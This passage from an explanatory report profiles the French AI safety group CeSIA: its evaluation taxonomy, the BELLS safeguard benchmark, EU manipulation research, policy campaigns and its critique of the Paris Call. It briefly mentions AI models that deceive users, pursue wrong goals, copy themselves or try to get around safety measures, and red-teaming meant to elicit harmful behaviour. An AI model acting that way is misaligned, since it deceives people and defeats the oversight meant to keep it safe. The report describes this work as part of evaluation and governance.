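Competition between developers and widespread use can make all of these worse. The categories are useful because they call for different remedies. Controlling access to a model can limit misuse, but it doesn't stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal. A case can fall into more than one category, as when a criminal uses a model that also deceives them.

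The Atlas also sorts safety evaluations into three types. Capability evaluations test whether a system can do something dangerous, such as copy itself to another computer. Propensity evaluations test what it tends to do by default. Control evaluations test whether safety measures would still work if the system tried to get around them.

A model that can deceive people but rarely does, for example, might therefore fail a capability test and pass a propensity test. Developers who publish results from only one kind of test leave out part of the risk.

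### BELLS and its successor

CeSIA's best-known technical project is BELLS (Benchmarks for the Evaluation of LLM Safeguards). It tests safeguards, which are separate programs that check users' requests to a language model and the model's answers. Diego Dorn, Alexandre Variengien, Segerie and Corruble presented it in 2024 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They found that existing safeguards often work poorly in situations their training did not prepare them for.

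Sources differ on who was most responsible for BELLS. CeSIA called Dorn the main contributor, while a profile of Variengien published by the OECD lists him as the project's leader. Both may be right if Variengien directed the project and Dorn did most of the work. The profile gives an outdated post for Variengien, so it is weak evidence of who leads the project now. Dorn has also been head teacher at some ML4Good camps.

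In 2025, Hadrien Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn followed it with "The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection". Mariaccia was a research engineer on CeSIA's launch team.

CeSIA does this research partly to support its public arguments. Its launch post said that technical work can create "new narratives" for discussions of AI risk, and the narrative it drew from BELLS was that safeguards "are not ready yet". CeSIA therefore has an interest in finding weaknesses. That does not make its results wrong, but tests by other groups would make the conclusion more convincing.

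### The EU contract on harmful manipulation

CeSIA now also does research for the EU AI Office. From 2026 to 2028, it is part of a group of organizations studying harmful manipulation, in which an AI model influences people in ways that hurt them or others, for example through deceptive advice. In his CV, Segerie lists Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp as partners and says the work focuses on risk modeling.

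The contract is part of a €9.08 million tender for outside help assessing general-purpose AI models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Other parts of the tender cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and wider social risks. A LessWrong post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, puts the budget for the manipulation part at €1.2 million. The signed contract's value and CeSIA's share of it are unconfirmed.

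Risk modeling means working out the steps by which a harm could happen, how likely each step is and how bad the result would be. For the related contract on weapons, FAR.AI (2026) explained in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that its team will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, which will then guide the testing. If the manipulation project follows the same order, CeSIA's risk models will help determine what its partners test. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation project, where it will try to make AI models behave harmfully.

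Segerie calls himself an "official evaluator" for the Code of Practice. The tender is for technical assistance, so his group supplies analysis and tools but has no power to decide whether a company has broken the rules.

CeSIA, its partners and the AI Office launched the project in Brussels around the end of February 2026, CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* reported. They plan to produce quantitative risk models and evaluation tools. No results have been confirmed yet.

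### Who leads research now

Segerie appears to lead CeSIA's research. The OECD profile *Charbel-Raphael Segerie* describes him as leading both research and education there, and he co-authored the Atlas, both 2025 reviews, BELLS and its successor. The profile is undated, but it describes the textbook as still in development, so it probably reflects his role in 2024 or 2025. No source from 2026 names a separate head of research.

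CeSIA's recent hiring also suggests that it is not expanding its technical research. CeSIA's *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026) advertised three posts, none of them in teaching or technical research.

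## Who does the policy work and public communication

Charles Martinet has led CeSIA's policy work since its launch in late 2024. According to his OECD profile, he also coordinates research on international governance at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. He previously took part as an independent expert in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

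Martinet has a master's in international governance from Sciences Po in Paris and has worked at France's Ministry of Economy, the European Parliament and the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute. He was a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization.

In his CV from early 2026, Segerie divides the team's work into three tracks:

- **France:** national AI policy, and influence on the G7, the group of large advanced economies that France chaired in 2026
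- **Europe:** putting the AI Act into practice
- **International:** the campaign for a binding agreement on AI red lines

The CV does not name a head for any track. Segerie calls himself "initiator & co-lead" of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the main international project. Pauline Charazac was the campaign's engagement lead in December 2025. Who leads the French and European tracks is unconfirmed. In a team of seven, the same people may well work on all three tracks.

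### France: summits and an opinion poll

CeSIA's first big opportunity at home was the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. CeSIA co-organized a symposium on AI safety, where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell gave the main speeches. It also hosted an official side event with GovAI, the UN and METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. It contributed to a French-Indian round table at Sciences Po as well.

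Segerie notes that the final report of the summit's public consultation cites CeSIA 11 times, which suggests that the organizers read its contributions. But in a newsletter from about May 2026, CeSIA complained that President Emmanuel Macron had promised at the summit that France and Europe would "accelerate", while governments made no significant progress on coordinating their response to AI risks.

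CeSIA tried again before the 2026 G7 meetings. Around March, it co-organized a panel at Sciences Po on turning broad principles into concrete rules, according to its *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026). Bengio took part, along with diplomats and experts from France, Britain, India and Switzerland. In May, CeSIA ran a consultation with the Paris Peace Forum, which holds an annual conference on international cooperation. Their questionnaire, *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research*, was for researchers working in the public interest.

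CeSIA also commissioned a survey of French opinion from the polling company OpinionWay. It published the main results in CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*:

- 8% wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe.
- 42% wanted to slow it down strongly or pause it temporarily.
- 62% wanted AI to be directed above all towards "safety, rights and ethics", and 21% towards "performance and innovation".
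- 78% were worried that AI could help people design chemical or biological weapons.
- 75% feared losing control of some AI systems.
- Nearly 80% supported international agreements banning uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

The results are hard to assess because the newsletter gives no sample size, survey dates or full wording of the questions. CeSIA writes that everyone is united against faster AI development, but half of respondents chose neither acceleration nor a strong slowdown or pause. That half may include people who are happy with the current pace, want a mild slowdown or have no opinion.

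The question about priorities also combines safety, rights and ethics in one answer, so it does not show how many people would choose safety alone. The poll is stronger evidence for the claim that few French people want to go faster than for the claim that most want to stop. CeSIA nevertheless concluded that France had a "democratic mandate" to seek stronger international rules during its G7 presidency.

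### Europe: the Code of Practice and the July 2026 letter

Segerie writes that the final draft of the Code of Practice included some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word, but he does not identify the passages. Other contributors may have made the same suggestions, so CeSIA's influence is hard to judge.

After helping with the rules, CeSIA turned to their enforcement. On 9 July 2026 it sent an open letter to the president of the European Commission, asking the EU to apply the AI Act diligently. Six other European organizations joined CeSIA in this request, as did Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who guided the law to adoption.

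The timing mattered because the Commission was about to gain new powers over providers of general-purpose models. From 2 August it could demand documents, have models evaluated, order corrections and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. CeSIA doubted the Commission would use these powers firmly. In its newsletter on the poll, CeSIA had pointed to the slow and weak penalties the Commission had imposed on digital platforms.

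*Attachez vos ceintures*, CeSIA's July newsletter, argues for enforcement by comparing AI with aviation. In Europe, any single failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, which is less than once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The EU's aviation agency checks this itself, and its pilots join the test flights.

CeSIA points out that even a pressure cooker needs outside certification. AI companies, by contrast, assess their own models against risk limits they set themselves. The European Commission can now order an evaluation, but companies can still release a model without an independent one.

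The comparison is a better argument for independent checks than for a numerical standard. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part will fail from tests and long experience, but nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a language model will cause a catastrophe.

The newsletter also answers three common objections to the AI Act. The first is that the Act slows the use of AI. CeSIA replies that these rules apply to a handful of leading providers and require nothing of users. The second is that the Act made Europe fall behind. CeSIA replies that the Act did not exist when ChatGPT came out and that it applies to foreign companies too. The third is that regulation hinders innovation. CeSIA replies that aviation developed because of its safety standards, but offers no evidence that AI would do the same.

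CeSIA was by then also working for the Commission, under a contract with the AI Office on harmful manipulation. The contract evidently did not stop it from pressing the Commission in public. But CeSIA has some interest in the outcome, because stricter enforcement would probably increase demand for the kind of evaluation tools that it and its partners are building.

### International: the Global Call for AI Red Lines

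CeSIA developed the Global Call with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to Segerie's launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The Call set a 2026 deadline for governments to reach an agreement. Possible bans include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and using it for mass surveillance.

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Call on 22 September 2025 at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Three days later, the organizers were due to present it at AI Safety Connect, at UN headquarters in New York. Two co-founders of The Future Society, the campaign's partner, had started that series of meetings, according to Communications of the ACM.

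Segerie also writes that Bengio highlighted the Call at the UN Security Council. These appearances brought the Call to diplomats' attention, but they did not mean the UN had endorsed it.

#### Who signed

More than 200 people and 70 organizations had signed by the launch. They included the prominent AI scientists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* also lists the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry. Several signatories were current or former employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or the Chinese company Baidu, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, but their signatures do not commit those companies to anything.

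The reported number of former heads of state who signed varies, probably because more people signed after the launch. Segerie's CV from early 2026 gives 10, and CeSIA's recruitment post from May gives 11. Both give 12 Nobel laureates. An undated Blog Watch article gives 9 former heads of state and 10 laureates.

A coalition this broad needed a text that people with different worries could accept. The Global Call for AI Red Lines warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and loss of human control. In the comments on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the LessWrong version of the announcement, one reader was disappointed that the Call did not mention human extinction. Another thought extinction might be too vague for such an appeal. That reader thought a disaster would probably look more like a gradual increase in AI's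 autonomy, which the Call does mention.

#### What governments have done since

CeSIA spent early 2026 trying to turn the signatures into negotiations. In February, at the AI summit in Delhi, it held a workshop on defining unacceptable risks with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Participants at another workshop that month, at UNESCO in Paris, reached a consensus on the "political bottlenecks" blocking red lines, according to Segerie. This is a much smaller step than agreeing on the red lines themselves.

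Governments have since paid more attention to the subject. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. France did not sign. Two days later, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. That summer, China had founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined. CeSIA thought the organization could lead to international standards.

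The Call demanded an international agreement on AI red lines, and with less than a month of 2026 left, no binding one is confirmed. It is also unclear how much the Call contributed to the new diplomatic activity, since AI advanced quickly over the same period and gave governments other reasons to act.

CeSIA has also helped draft possible terms for such an agreement. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model treaty written with more than 25 governance specialists. CeSIA worked on the part about red lines, which would ban autonomous cyberweapons, help with developing weapons of mass destruction, and the circumvention of human control. In its July newsletter, CeSIA wrote that bans need institutions to enforce them.

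#### The submissions to the UN

CeSIA analyzed 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and other groups discuss international rules. The submissions came from governments, companies, universities and civil society organizations. CeSIA found that 73% mentioned safety and nine in ten proposed at least one governance measure. Binding measures were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies.

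These results describe the people and organizations that chose to write to the UN, though CeSIA presented them as what "the world" wants. Those who wrote probably care more about AI governance than most. A submission can also mention safety without it being the writer's main concern. But CeSIA put every submission online with the quotations behind its figures, so critics can check its classifications.

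### Two papers on international cooperation

Two papers from 2025 are about how countries could cooperate on AI in practice. The first, "A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development", is a joint report by CeSIA, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and five other institutions in Canada, Germany, Sweden and France. Martinet, Segerie and Bengio are among its authors. Segerie's CV lists Martinet first, but it shortens author lists, so the order does not prove who led the writing.

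The report responds to the concentration of AI capabilities in very few hands. As the Paris Peace Forum (2025) explained when it presented the report, it proposes that countries pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent to protect their sovereignty, economic competitiveness and security.

This goes beyond CeSIA's usual argument for limits, because the countries would build advanced AI together. The two ideas are compatible if the joint project respects the red lines and gives its members more influence over the rules. But another strong developer could intensify the competition CeSIA warns about.

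The second paper is "In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?", by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, including Segerie and Bengio. It starts from the worry that joint research between rivals could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. Because these risks vary by topic, the paper compares different areas of safety research.

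Bucknall and colleagues find that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for joint research. Verification means checking whether another party is keeping to an agreement about AI, and shared protocols are common procedures for safety work. Verification is particularly relevant to CeSIA's campaign for red lines. Joint research could produce better inspection methods, though governments would still have to let inspectors in.

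### The newsletter and advice to YouTubers

CeSIA publishes its newsletter in French and English. The 2026 editions open with an unsigned essay, followed by short news items on new AI capabilities, harmful incidents, geopolitics and law, and then CeSIA's own activities. Arthur Grimonpont was head of editorial in December 2025, but his role in the newsletter is unconfirmed.

CeSIA regularly compares AI with other industries in its public writing. Its May 2026 recruitment post, for example, compares AI with banking before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks used their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed, and credit rating agencies took money from the firms whose products they rated. CeSIA argues that AI companies likewise have too much control over the checks on their own risks.

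CeSIA advises YouTubers who make videos about AI, to reach people who would never subscribe to a policy newsletter. CeSIA's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* describes this work and requests funding for one full-time person for three to six months. CeSIA argued that the public and journalists increasingly look for information about AI online but find little that is both accessible and reliable. Its main evidence of success was the video with 4 million views, but the view count does not show what people learned or how much CeSIA's advice improved the video.

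Lola Elissalde worked on communication at the launch, but who has run it since the May 2026 recruitment is unconfirmed.

### CeSIA's criticism of the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a meeting of political leaders, AI companies and researchers. The meeting produced the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Who spoke for CeSIA is unconfirmed.

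The declaration does contain some substantial promises. Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the parties agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

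But the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) largely supports CeSIA's criticism. It sets no deadlines, penalties or common limit on acceptable risk. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On serious incidents, the signatories recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they do not commit to creating one.

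The gap is easiest to see against the goals that CeSIA had set in May for the following 18 months:

| CeSIA's goal | What the Paris Call offers |
|---|---|
| Precise technical thresholds for risk | A common framework for evaluation and risk management, without thresholds |
| Evaluation that does not depend on companies' goodwill | Independent evaluation, with room for developers to decide when it is appropriate |
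| Disclosure required by law | A promise by developers to disclose capabilities and risks |
| International coordination, so that cautious companies do not lose out | Shared methods and information, without several of the main competitors |

The strongest passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. The strength of this commitment depends on the country, because a government without demanding standards would have little to enforce.

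CeSIA has reason to distrust promises that companies can withdraw. It organized its March 2026 workshop for AI company staff partly because, in CeSIA's account, Anthropic had announced it was abandoning a commitment not to train and deploy models without safety guarantees. Anthropic is now a signatory of the Paris Call.

The list of signatories is another weakness. The Dutch government lists nine countries, including France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. Some countries may have signed later, but that would not explain why the Dutch list omits Sakana AI. The United States took part in the talks but did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.
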